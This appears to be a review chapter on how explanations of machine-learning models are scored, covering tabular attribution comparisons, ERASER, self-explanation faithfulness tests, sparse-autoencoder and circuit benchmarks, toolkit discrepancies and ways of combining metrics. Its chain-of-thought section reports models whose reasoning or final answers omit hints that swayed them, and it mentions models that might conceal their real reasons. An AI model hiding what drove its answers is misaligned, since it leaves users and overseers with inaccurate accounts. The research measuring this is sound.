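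In the most recent of these comparisons, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (May 2026), Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation is occlusion applied to tables, with each feature's average as the replacement value. The researchers trained logistic regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and XGBoost on each dataset. They then selected up to five cases per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five that all three got wrong.

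Pereira and colleagues grouped the results by the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses. The table shows the mean scores for correctly classified cases in the largest group, where the models' F1 scores were between 70% and 75%.

| Metric | Better | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | Higher | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 |
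| Selectivity | Lower | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.170 | 1.110 | 0.134 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Lower | 0.375 | 1.765 | 0.837 |

Feature ablation leads by a large margin on the faithfulness estimate, but this result is partly circular because the metric compares attributions with the effects of replacing features, which feature ablation also measures. The three methods score nearly the same on selectivity, which removes features cumulatively, like a deletion curve.

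Pereira and colleagues describe LIME as generally the most stable method. Their results support this for maximum sensitivity, where LIME has the lowest mean in all 20 groups (ten ranges of F1 score, each split into correct and wrong predictions). For average sensitivity, feature ablation has a lower mean than LIME in ten of the 20 groups.

They also expected better models to receive better explanations, but found only a weak relationship. They suggest that the dataset's complexity matters more. Their strongest evidence is a correlation of 0.71 between the number of features and the complexity score. However, that score is an entropy whose maximum is the logarithm of the number of features, so it can rise just because a table has more columns. The correlations for the other metrics were weak to moderate.

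### Findings that recur and findings that reverse

| Finding | Supporting result | Conflicting result |
|---|---|---|
| **Recurs** | | |
| No method wins on every metric | Li and colleagues, Klein and colleagues, Sithakoul and colleagues, Pereira and colleagues | None of the four |
| A metric favours methods that work the same way | Occlusion in Klein and colleagues; feature ablation in Pereira and colleagues | None of the four |
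| On tables, estimates of Shapley values are more faithful than LIME | Sithakoul and colleagues; faithfulness estimate in Pereira and colleagues | Little difference in selectivity in Pereira and colleagues |
| **Reverses** | | |
| Grad-CAM is among the most faithful methods | Photographs in Li and colleagues; images with convolutional networks in Klein and colleagues | Volumes in Klein and colleagues |
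| Integrated gradients has poor maximum sensitivity | Sixth of seven in Li and colleagues | First of 17 on images in Klein and colleagues |
| LIME gives the most concentrated explanations | Sithakoul and colleagues | Feature ablation usually does in Pereira and colleagues |
| VarGrad makes gradients more faithful | Hooker and colleagues, with retraining | No substantial gain in Klein and colleagues, without retraining |

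Most of the findings that recur across these studies are about metrics, and most of those that reverse from one study to another are about which method to use. The tabular-data studies by Sithakoul and colleagues and by Pereira and colleagues do not test LATEC's main recommendation, since neither reports results for Expected Gradients.

### Why rankings reverse

Different settings probably explain at least two of the reversals. Li and colleagues attribute the instability of integrated gradients to negative values, which many other methods don't produce. Klein and colleagues kept only positive attributions for every method, which removes the suspected cause. The LIME studies used different surrogate models. Sithakoul and colleagues used a sparse linear model, which sets many coefficients to 0, while Pereira and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but rarely makes them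 exactly 0. Sithakoul and colleagues also left feature ablation out of their results, so they compared LIME with a different set of methods.

Differences between models explain other changes, as with Grad-CAM's grid in ResNet50 and VGG16. In the test with pasted objects, Li and colleagues saw rankings change even between networks of the same design when they altered the training settings.

Chance is harder to rule out, because few teams repeat the training. Klein and colleagues did not retrain their networks with different seeds, so the spread in their tables measures disagreement between metrics, not the uncertainty of each rank. Li and colleagues based their stability scores on 50 images. Pereira and colleagues drew their cases only once, and some of their results suggest noise. In three of the ten F1 ranges for correct predictions, LIME's mean maximum sensitivity is lower than its mean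 average sensitivity. The largest of several changes can't be smaller than their average, so the two metrics must have used different random draws or settings. Chance could plausibly reverse near-ties such as the infidelity scores for the diamonds, but not a gap as large as the one between 0.302 and 0.884.

Some reversals may reflect real differences between tasks. Klein and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps were coarser and blockier on volumes than on images, which would make them less faithful on volumes under any metric. But the study also used different networks and metric settings for its medical volumes, and some of these networks were much less accurate, at about 80% on one dataset. To isolate the effect of the data, a researcher would have to change the data while keeping the network's design and the settings as similar as possible, and repeat the training several times.

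### The limits of comparing feature attributions

LATEC, BEExAI and the studies by Li and colleagues and by Pereira and colleagues rank only data-driven feature attributions and include no method that draws on an ontology, a knowledge graph or expert rules. Klein and colleagues deliberately left out symbolic explanations, along with metrics that could not be applied to every method. The evidence for knowledge-driven methods comes from smaller studies, such as Panigutti and colleagues' comparison of Doctor XAI with and without its ontology.

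The gap exists partly because most metrics require one number for each input feature. For example, the hybrid explanation that assigned 0.5 to the approved applicant's "ability to repay" gives no separate values for income and employment, so a program that removes one feature at a time can't score it. Splitting the 0.5 equally would let the program compute a score, but that score would be for the Shapley values of income and employment, not for the explanation the ontology produced.

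## Scoring explanations of language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has no single output like the loan model's 0.9. Researchers usually fix a response and measure how probable the model finds it:

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and yₜ is its t-th token. A program can delete a word from the prompt and record how far this number falls. But each token also depends on the earlier part of the response. If the model has already written "refused because the applicant has no steady", the next word is almost certainly "job", even if the program has deleted the applicant's employment from the prompt. The employment record would therefore get a low importance score for that word.

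Words also interact, as "not" does with "reliable", so almost every sentence poses the same difficulty as income and employment in the loan model. A language model can also write its own explanation, which contains no numbers for a deletion test to rank. Dembinsky and colleagues found only two groups of metrics in published use for such explanations. They think 15 more groups could be adapted, but none of the groups applies only to written explanations. Their search ended in January 2025, and many of the tests described here are newer.

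### Attributing an answer to words in the prompt

Benchmarks for text began with classifiers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the correct label. The texts range from single sentences to reports of medical trials, with average lengths from 16 to 4,761 tokens. ERASER scores an explanation by its agreement with the marked passages and by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. These are the results for film reviews:

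| Method | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher) | Sufficiency (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Plain gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six and the best sufficiency on six. Ranking methods by plausibility would therefore usually produce a different winner than ranking them by faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard" and did not prioritize any metric.

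They also tested systems in which one network selects words and a second classifies the text from those words alone. They regard these explanations as faithful by construction. That is true of the second network, but the first processes the whole text, and the selected words don't show why it selected them. On film reviews, one such system classified slightly better without training on the human markings (an F1 score of 0.920, against 0.914 with it). Without that training, its selections matched marked passages less well (an F1 score of 0.012, against 0.124) but matched individual marked words better (0.322, against 0.285).

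Newer work applies similar tests to models that generate text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores token attributions for fixed prompts and responses on six models, using four tests that include infidelity and deletion. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies a bias in tests that use each token's attribution as the probability of keeping it. If two methods rank the tokens identically but their attributions average 0.8 and 0.2, the first method keeps four times as many tokens. The model can then reproduce its answer more easily, which makes the first method look more faithful. The paper controls the amount of text kept before comparing methods.

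*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links each generated token to the prompt and to earlier generated tokens, to account for the dependence on earlier output. Its graphs improved the deletion scores of five attribution methods in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average. The comparisons reuse the same two models and two similar metrics, so they are weaker evidence than 40 independent tests.

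### Changing what the explanation names

Researchers can test what a written explanation claims about the input by changing that input. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) asks models for a list of important words, a copy of the text with the important words removed, or an edited text that should reverse the answer. The researchers then give the model the altered text and check whether its answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses the edited-text version with ten models. It also measures the size of the edit and its overlap with words that people marked as evidence.

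Checking only whether the answer changes is a crude way to test an explanation, because it misses inputs that affect the score without changing the decision. Suppose a language model decided loan applications exactly as the loan formula does, and cited the applicant's good repayment record as the reason for an approval. Removing the record would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.6, which is still above the threshold of 0.5, so the loan would still be approved. The explanation would fail the test even though the record contributed 0.3 to the score.

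*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also change a model's output, and argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. Sensitivity to trivial edits is a strong objection to a test that uses a single edit, but researchers can partly answer it by comparing edits to the named words with random edits of the same size.

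*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits the explanation instead. The model answers a question with its own explanation in the prompt, rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, and then answers again in a new session. The original explanation counts as faithful if the answer changes as intended. However, this shows only that the model follows reasons given in its prompt. A model that always did so would get a perfect score, regardless of what had produced its first answer.

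### Checking what the explanation leaves out

Other tests check explanations for omissions. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions and checked whether the model's new explanation mentioned them. In one example, a model had to decide whether a text about a man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. Calling a nearby building "greyish" changed the answer from "undetermined" (99.8% probability) to "yes" (93.8%). The new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention "greyish."

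An earlier test by Atanasova and colleagues considered only insertions that changed the answer and counted how many the explanation mentioned. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count mentions of harmless insertions, and correlate mentions with changes of answer. This removes the easy trick but makes the score depend on how rare influential insertions are, as an invented example shows:

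| | Detailed explanations | Brief explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Influential insertions mentioned | 80% | 40% |
| Harmless insertions mentioned | 20% | 2% |
| Correlation if half of insertions are influential | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Correlation if there are 100 harmless insertions for each influential one | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The detailed explanations score better in the first case and the brief ones in the second, although neither kind has changed. On one real dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of a model with 72 billion parameters. To solve this problem, Siegel and colleagues request explanations of several lengths, plot the two percentages against each other and compute the area under the resulting curve. The result, F-AUROC, ranges from 0.5 to 1 and doesn't depend on how rare influential insertions are. A model that could produce both kinds of explanation in the table would score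 0.83.

They studied 75 models and found that within a model family, larger models were more faithful. They caution that their questions require only common sense, so the reasons that sound natural may also be the real ones. A model that conceals its real reasons could behave differently. Their program also matches words instead of meanings, so "greyish is irrelevant" counts as mentioning "greyish", but a synonym doesn't.

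To test whether a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, is faithful, researchers often plant a hint that suggests a particular answer. If the hint influences the model's answer, a faithful chain should acknowledge it. It is hard to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains from 12 models whose answers had followed the hint. A keyword search rated 74.4% of the chains faithful, keywords combined with a language model 82.6%, and a separate language model acting as judge 69.7%. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first by the second classifier and seventh by the third. The classifiers differ partly because a chain can mention a hint without stating that the answer depended on it.

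The measured rate of acknowledging hints depends even more on whether the researcher checks the model's reasoning or its final answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), keyword matching detected acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. A user who sees only the answer would get a much less complete account than a researcher who reads the reasoning.

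### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests with planted hints stop working as models become harder to mislead. They use a form of forward simulation, with language models in place of human participants:

1. A model answers a question about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
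2. The researchers choose another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. Five other language models predict the first model's answer to the new case, once without its explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers count the correct predictions.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

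normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or 33%. A negative gain means the explanations mislead the predictors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, with increases of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was largest for diabetes cases (42.8%) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6.0%). Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but proprietary models showed no clear trend.

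Some remaining errors occur because models answer the same question inconsistently. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach a gain of 77.8%, while the model's explanations achieved 35.6%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall.

An explanation can also help because it is sensible, even if it reflects nothing particular to the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

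| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of it doesn't require access to the model's reasoning. A substitute may still be accurate, though, if the two models reason alike.

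An average gain can also hide serious failures. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

### Checking whether a cited fact mattered

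Some systems retrieve passages or knowledge-graph facts, add them to the prompt and have the language model cite them. A cited fact can be true and relevant without influencing the answer, because the model may have learned the same fact in training.

Suppose a lender's handbook requires six months in a job, and a model gives that figure and cites the handbook. A researcher can change the passage to nine months and ask again. If the model now answers nine, the passage influenced it. If it still answers six, it was relying on its training or on another passage. Deleting the passage is a weaker test, since the model might still answer six from memory even if it had used the handbook the first time. For a path through a knowledge graph, the researcher can alter each link in turn, then alter facts the model didn't cite, and compare the effects. These tests don't require retraining, unlike those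 for knowledge graph completion, because the facts are in the prompt.

If two passages state the same rule, changing one may have no effect, so the researcher should also change them together. Long answers are harder to compare, because two texts can differ in wording but agree in substance. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts sufficiency and comprehensiveness to this case. It prompts the model with only the selected source sentences, then with everything except them, and measures how well each new text preserves the original statement. The first score should be high and the second low, so low comprehensiveness is good, whereas in ERASER high comprehensiveness is good.

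The paper compares texts using a model that judges whether one text implies the other and a numerical measure of similarity. Methods that select sentences by shared words do better on the similarity measure because the wording overlaps. A citation test that used only this measure could give a source a high score for resembling the answer.

### SHAP scores for features inside a network

Tests that examine only an explanation's wording can't show whether the real cause influenced the model's computation as the model wrote the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes planting a cause and testing whether it affects the network's activations during writing, even if the text never mentions that cause. Other researchers explain the activations directly instead of studying the text.

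A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers usually label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, such as texts expressing praise.

These labels show when a feature is active but not what it does. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, tested whether attribution methods can show what it does. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a classifier, called a probe, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive or negative, and computed SHAP values for the probe. Then they steered GPT-2 by raising one feature's activation at a time, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

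The comparison of the two sets of results covers 116 features that were active in at least 5% of reviews and had a non-zero weight in a linear probe. The table gives rank correlations between each score and the effect of steering.

| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |

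Both SHAP correlations with size were significant, but neither correlation with direction was. SHAP therefore gave some indication of which features had large effects, but not of whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". The linear probe's weights indicated direction but not size. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that researchers should evaluate the two abilities separately. They also found that SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input agreed with one another far more (0.42 to 0.80) than with the effects of steering, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

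Averaging may explain why the SHAP values failed on direction. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in the test reviews and in a background sample. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign largely due to chance. SHAP values for individual reviews don't have this problem. Among active features, their correlation with the direction of the effect of switching a feature off was 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averages.

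The study also uses SHAP values to explain a linear probe but intervenes in GPT-2, which may not use the same features as the probe. The SHAP values are exact for the probe. A low correlation is good evidence against using them to predict GPT-2's behaviour, but weaker evidence that SHAP misrepresents the probe.

In a second experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed either added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only word expressing sentiment from a sentence. SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features changed by an addition, with an AUROC of 0.792, but did little better than chance for deletions, at 0.520. Attributions for the rejected loan applicant missed the lack of a job in much the same way.

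### Benchmarks for features and circuits

Testing one autoencoder in one small model can't show which methods work in general. SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, compares more than 200 sparse autoencoders on the same evaluations. Some evaluations measure the standard criteria, which are how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs the activations and how few features it needs. Others test practical uses, such as removing one concept without disturbing the rest. Karvonen and colleagues found that improvements on the standard criteria didn't reliably lead to better results on the practical tests.

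The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues (2025), sets the models, tasks and metrics for testing two kinds of method. The first kind looks for a circuit, the set of connections in a network that carries out a task. The benchmark keeps the connections that a method ranks highest, replaces the signals in the others with signals from a different input, and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains. This is similar to an insertion curve inside the network. The second kind looks for where a network stores a quantity, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. The benchmark copies that quantity from one input to another and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. On this test, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's ordinary neurons.

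Before such benchmarks, a research team could choose a task and a metric to suit its own method. MIB lets teams compare circuits of different sizes on the same network, but a circuit that preserves the model's behaviour isn't necessarily the one the model uses, since several circuits may be sufficient. InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reduces this uncertainty with small transformers trained to carry out a task through a known circuit, so researchers can check a method's answer connection by connection. The training also limits how much the rest of the network contributes. An ordinary language model may spread the same task over many overlapping parts, so a method that recovers the planted circuits could still miss much of what a larger model does.

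## What a complete and comparable benchmark would need

SAEBench, MIB and InterpBench each test explanations of a network's internal workings. Software for scoring other kinds of explanation is also narrow. At the end of 2022, Le and colleagues found 17 evaluation toolkits containing 86 metrics. No toolkit covered more than six of the Co-12 properties, and eight toolkits covered only one, most often correctness. Five properties had no metric in any toolkit: covariate complexity (whether people understand the features), composition (the format), confidence, context (the user's needs) and controllability.

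Most of the 86 metrics were for one form of explanation, feature attribution. Heatmaps could be scored with 52 of them and other feature attributions with 51, and many worked for both, but only two worked for decision trees or rules. Only five toolkits included data with reference explanations. Some of the software was also hard to use. Le and colleagues rated each toolkit from 0 to 5 on maintenance, contact with users and documentation, and one of them, Doctor XAvIer, got 0 on all three.

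### What has changed since the toolkit survey

*Open and Extensible Benchmark for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (*Algorithms*, 2025) describes XAIB, an open benchmark that scores both feature attributions and explanations by example. Its developers compare it with five earlier benchmarks, including Saliency Eval, which tests explanations of text classifiers, and Compare-xAI, which uses small tests like those in software engineering.

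| Benchmark | Co-12 properties covered | Version numbers | Results online | Data and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency Eval | 4 | No | No | Fixed datasets |
| XAI-Bench | 2 | No | No | Synthetic tests |
| OpenXAI | 3 | Yes | Yes | Fixed datasets and models |
| Compare-xAI | 4 | No | Yes | Fixed tests |
| M4 | 1 | Yes | No | Any that work with its software framework |
| XAIB | 6 | Yes | Yes | Any that fit its interface |

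Together the six benchmarks cover nine properties, two more than the 17 toolkits, but this count depends on how researchers classify the metrics. One of the two additional properties, covariate complexity, comes from a metric in XAIB. The other, context, is there largely because XAIB's developers class Compare-xAI's stress tests as a measure of context. Le and colleagues had examined the same software and put those tests under correctness and coherence. The two teams also disagree about XAI-Bench's faithfulness metric, which Le and colleagues count as correctness and XAIB's developers count as completeness.

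More metrics exist in published papers than in software. Dembinsky and colleagues found at least one metric for every combination of their seven desiderata and five forms of explanation. But they included metrics that could plausibly be adapted to a form even if nobody had tried, and most of the metrics for natural language explanations are of this untried kind.

A metric can fail to measure the property it was designed for. XAIB measures correctness with a weight randomisation test, where a higher score is better. Random numbers scored 1.78, LIME 0.99 and SHAP 0.88. Random numbers also beat both methods on contrastivity and compactness, and an explanation that never changed had the best continuity score. Baselines that ignored the model therefore scored best on four of the six properties. XAIB's developers expected the correctness result, and they include such baselines to expose weak metrics.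 A benchmark could cover all twelve properties with metrics like these and still not identify a good explanation.

### One metric in four programs

Toolkits that implement the same metric may still give different scores. Le and colleagues tested this with infidelity because more toolkits had implemented it than any other metric. Infidelity measures how badly an attribution predicts changes in the model's output, so lower scores are better. The researchers explained a network's prediction for one image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using three methods: integrated gradients, saliency (plain gradients) and GradientShap, which averages gradients at points between the input and randomly chosen baselines. They then scored the three explanations with the metric's original code and with three toolkits, all at their default settings.

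| Program | Integrated gradients | GradientShap | Saliency | Saliency ÷ integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |

Le and colleagues attribute the gaps to the programs' default perturbations. Each program alters the image in its own way before comparing the predicted change with the real one. Infidelity squares the error, so a larger perturbation can greatly inflate the score. For the same reason, if the lender's loan model gives scores out of 100 instead of 1, the infidelity of the Shapley values with single removals rises from 0.042 to 417, although the explanation is just as good.

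A change of scale alone would have preserved the ratios between methods, but these changed too. Saliency scores far worse than the other two methods in Quantus, but only slightly worse than GradientShap in Captum. The order probably stayed the same because the saliency map was much noisier than the other two, enough to show under any of the four perturbations. The order of the other two methods is less certain. They differ by only 3% in Quantus, and Le and colleagues give one value per program with no measure of spread, so another set of random perturbations might reverse them.

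One image is enough to show that values from different toolkits can't be compared, but not that the ranking of explanation methods generally holds. In the loan model, the ranking changes: whether occlusion or Shapley values have the lower infidelity depends on the choice of removals. Le and colleagues conclude that comparisons within one toolkit are still valuable. This is true for the perturbation that the toolkit uses, but a different default could change which method scores best.

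They also recommend that developers check toolkits against each other and against the original code. Such checks can show that two programs differ, but not whether either has an error. A test case with answers worked out by hand would help find errors. For the loan model with single removals and a replacement value of 0, any correct program should return an infidelity of 0 for occlusion and 0.042 for Shapley values. Any other result would mean that the program has an error or a setting that its documentation should mention. Metric names also need checking, because Quantus uses "Avg-Sensitivity" for the metric that Captum calls "Sensitivity".

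### Scoring a rule and an attribution together

Comparing different forms of explanation is harder, because a deletion test needs a ranking of features, which a rule doesn't provide. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) compares methods for text classifiers and reports that feature-based explanations had higher fidelity than rule-based ones. The comparison included random rules and random feature scores, so each form had its own baseline. But a difference between two forms may come from how researchers make them comparable.

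The simplest way is to reduce each explanation to the set of features it names. Take the applicant who scores 0.9 and two explanations of the approval. One is the rule "approve if income and employment". The other is the two features with the highest Shapley values, which are history and, after breaking a tie with employment, income. The rule names occlusion's top two features, so these are the scores that occlusion and Shapley values got when each could name two features:

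| Explanation | Feature set | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Income, employment | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Top two Shapley features | History, income | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Each explanation scores better on one measure. The comparison is fair because both sets have two features. A counterfactual such as "the lender would have refused the loan without the job" names only employment, so its scores of 0.5 and 0.8 should be compared with those of other single features.

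The conversion discards the rule's "and". The false rule "approve if income or employment" names the same two features and would get the same scores. A test designed for rules separates the two. The lender approves two of the eight possible combinations of features. The "and" rule approves exactly those two, while the "or" rule approves six, of which only two are correct. The conversion also discards the sizes and signs of the Shapley values, so it would treat 0.3 and 0.25 the same as 0.9 and 0.01.

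Another option is to keep each explanation whole and use each one to answer the same questions about the model, as in forward simulation. Suppose a program has to predict the lender's decision for all eight combinations. If it treats every case outside the "and" rule as a refusal, it gets all eight right. If it instead adds the Shapley values to the base score of 0.1 and applies the threshold of 0.5, it gets six right. It wrongly predicts approval for the two applicants who have a repayment record and only one of the other two features. However, the Shapley values correctly show that the score falls by 0.3 when an applicant loses the repayment record, which can't be worked out from the rule.

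Neither approach is neutral, so a benchmark should use both and also score each form with its own metrics. Feature sets let a program test some claims in knowledge-driven explanations, provided the ontology's mapping is public. For example, to test the claim that "ability to repay" contributed 0.5 to the approved applicant's score, the program removes income and employment together, and the score falls by 0.5. But it could not test any part of the explanation that corresponds to no input, such as the lender's reason for requiring a job.

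### Ways of combining the scores

A benchmark needs to specify whether its scores will be used to name a best explanation. Compare-xAI combines its test results into one score through a hierarchy of categories, and M4 averages five faithfulness metrics. Even with two explanations and two metrics, the method of combining the metrics can determine which explanation ranks first.

| Method | Result for the rule and the Shapley pair | What a developer could adjust |
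|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | Tie, at 1.5 each | The competitors and the metrics |
| Weighted sum | The rule wins if comprehensiveness has less than 40% of the weight | The weights and the scaling |
| Minimum thresholds | Either, both or neither can pass | The thresholds |
| No single score | No overall winner | Which scores to emphasise |

Mean ranks ignore units, which makes them robust to the kind of inflation seen in Quantus. They also ignore the size of a difference, and they depend on which other explanations are compared. Adding the job counterfactual breaks the tie in favour of the Shapley pair, with a mean rank of 1.5 against 1.75 for the rule. Adding an explanation that names only history instead puts the rule ahead, 1.5 to 1.75. The two original explanations and their scores stay the same in both cases. A developer could therefore improve a method's rank by choosing the right weak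 competitors.

A weighted sum uses the size of each score. Let w be the weight of comprehensiveness:

total = w × comprehensiveness − (1 − w) × sufficiency

The rule's total is 0.8w − 0.3 and the Shapley pair's is 1.3w − 0.5. The totals are equal at w = 0.4, and the Shapley pair scores higher above that. With equal weights, it scores 0.15 to the rule's 0.1. But if the program first rescales each metric so that the better explanation gets 1 and the worse one gets 0, equal weights produce a tie. In a sum, a high score on one property can also offset a failure on another. An explanation that never changes is fast to compute and perfectly stable, so with enough weight on those properties it could outscore a faithful one.

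A threshold for each metric prevents that kind of compensation, but someone has to choose it. Requiring comprehensiveness of at least 0.5 and sufficiency of at most 0.4 accepts only the rule, while requiring at least 0.6 and at most 0.5 accepts only the Shapley pair. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing explanations with random baselines where no accepted threshold exists. A random pair of features for this applicant has an average comprehensiveness of 0.7 and an average sufficiency of 0.433. The rule is worse than this baseline on comprehensiveness and the Shapley pair is worse on sufficiency, so a benchmark that required an explanation to beat the baseline on both metrics would reject both explanations.

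Reporting each metric separately, without a single score, leaves developers less to gain from adjusting how scores are combined, although they can still advertise the metric on which they did best. It is the most defensible choice for faithfulness metrics that test different claims. A benchmark could still use thresholds to exclude explanations with failures that are unacceptable for any use, such as a saliency map that stays the same after the whole network is randomised. For a particular use, it could then rank the remaining explanations by one suitable metric, chosen before anyone has seen the scores.

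### Tuning the settings

A developer can win by changing only the replacement value, while keeping the same explanation method and formula for the total. On the loan model, this change can reverse the deletion ranking of Shapley values and occlusion. Either ranking would look credible in a paper that mentioned only one replacement value.

A developer who tries several settings of a metric is likely to find one where their method leads by chance. Suppose two methods are equally good, so each has an even chance of leading under any one setting. If the developer tries five settings and the results are independent, the chance that their method leads under at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Settings of the same metric usually give related results, so the real chance would be lower, but a reader who sees only the best result can't correct for the other four.

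XAIB argues that a benchmark with many metrics and datasets is hard to overfit and doesn't need a secret test set. That is reasonable if researchers must report every combination of metric and dataset, but if they can choose which to report, more combinations give them more chances to find one where their method leads.

The problem becomes more serious when a method optimises the metric directly. Many counterfactual methods search for small, plausible changes, and researchers then score the results for size and plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, according to which a measure may no longer be a good one once it becomes a target. A high score shows that the optimisation worked, as X-NeSyL's improved agreement with its own graph did, but a separate metric is needed to test whether the explanation is faithful.

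Using default settings for every method can put some at a disadvantage. LIME had only ten altered copies of each input in LATEC, and integrated gradients did far worse on CLEVR-XAI with a black baseline than with an average colour. It would be fairer to try the same number of settings for each method on development data, then run the chosen setting once on separate test data. The metric's settings should be the same for all methods. Where several are defensible, such as different replacement values, the benchmark should report the full range of results.

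### Checklists, leaderboards and standards

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use feature attributions:

1. The model and the output that the study explains
2. What counts as a feature, and any processing before display
3. The baseline or reference data
4. What it means for a feature to be absent
5. The path or sampling scheme
6. The mathematical properties the method does and doesn't have
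7. The computing budget, random seeds and uncertainty
8. The result of a sanity check
9. At least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric
10. Known weaknesses in this setting

The list would show many of the differences that make results hard to compare. A reader could see that one study replaced missing features with 0 and another with the average. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey also suggest first checking that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and definitions of absence, and then measuring the error of any approximation. Occlusion and Shapley values on the loan model pass all these checks, so their disagreement is real.

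The checklist is weaker on the metrics themselves. Authors may choose which faithfulness metric to report, so they can pick the one that favours their method. One of the two worked examples, for a credit-risk model, reports an infidelity of 0.012 and the amount of noise used, but it omits the toolkit version and the stability metric that item 9 requires. Le and colleagues' advice to report the toolkit's version and all the metric's settings would fill part of this gap. The checklist also applies only to attributions that divide a prediction among features, not to rules or counterfactuals. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

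A shared leaderboard makes scores even easier to compare, because they all come from the same data, models and code. The fourfold disagreement over infidelity could not arise on a single leaderboard. A leaderboard needs version numbers too, because a code update can change the scores and make old and new entries incomparable without anyone noticing.

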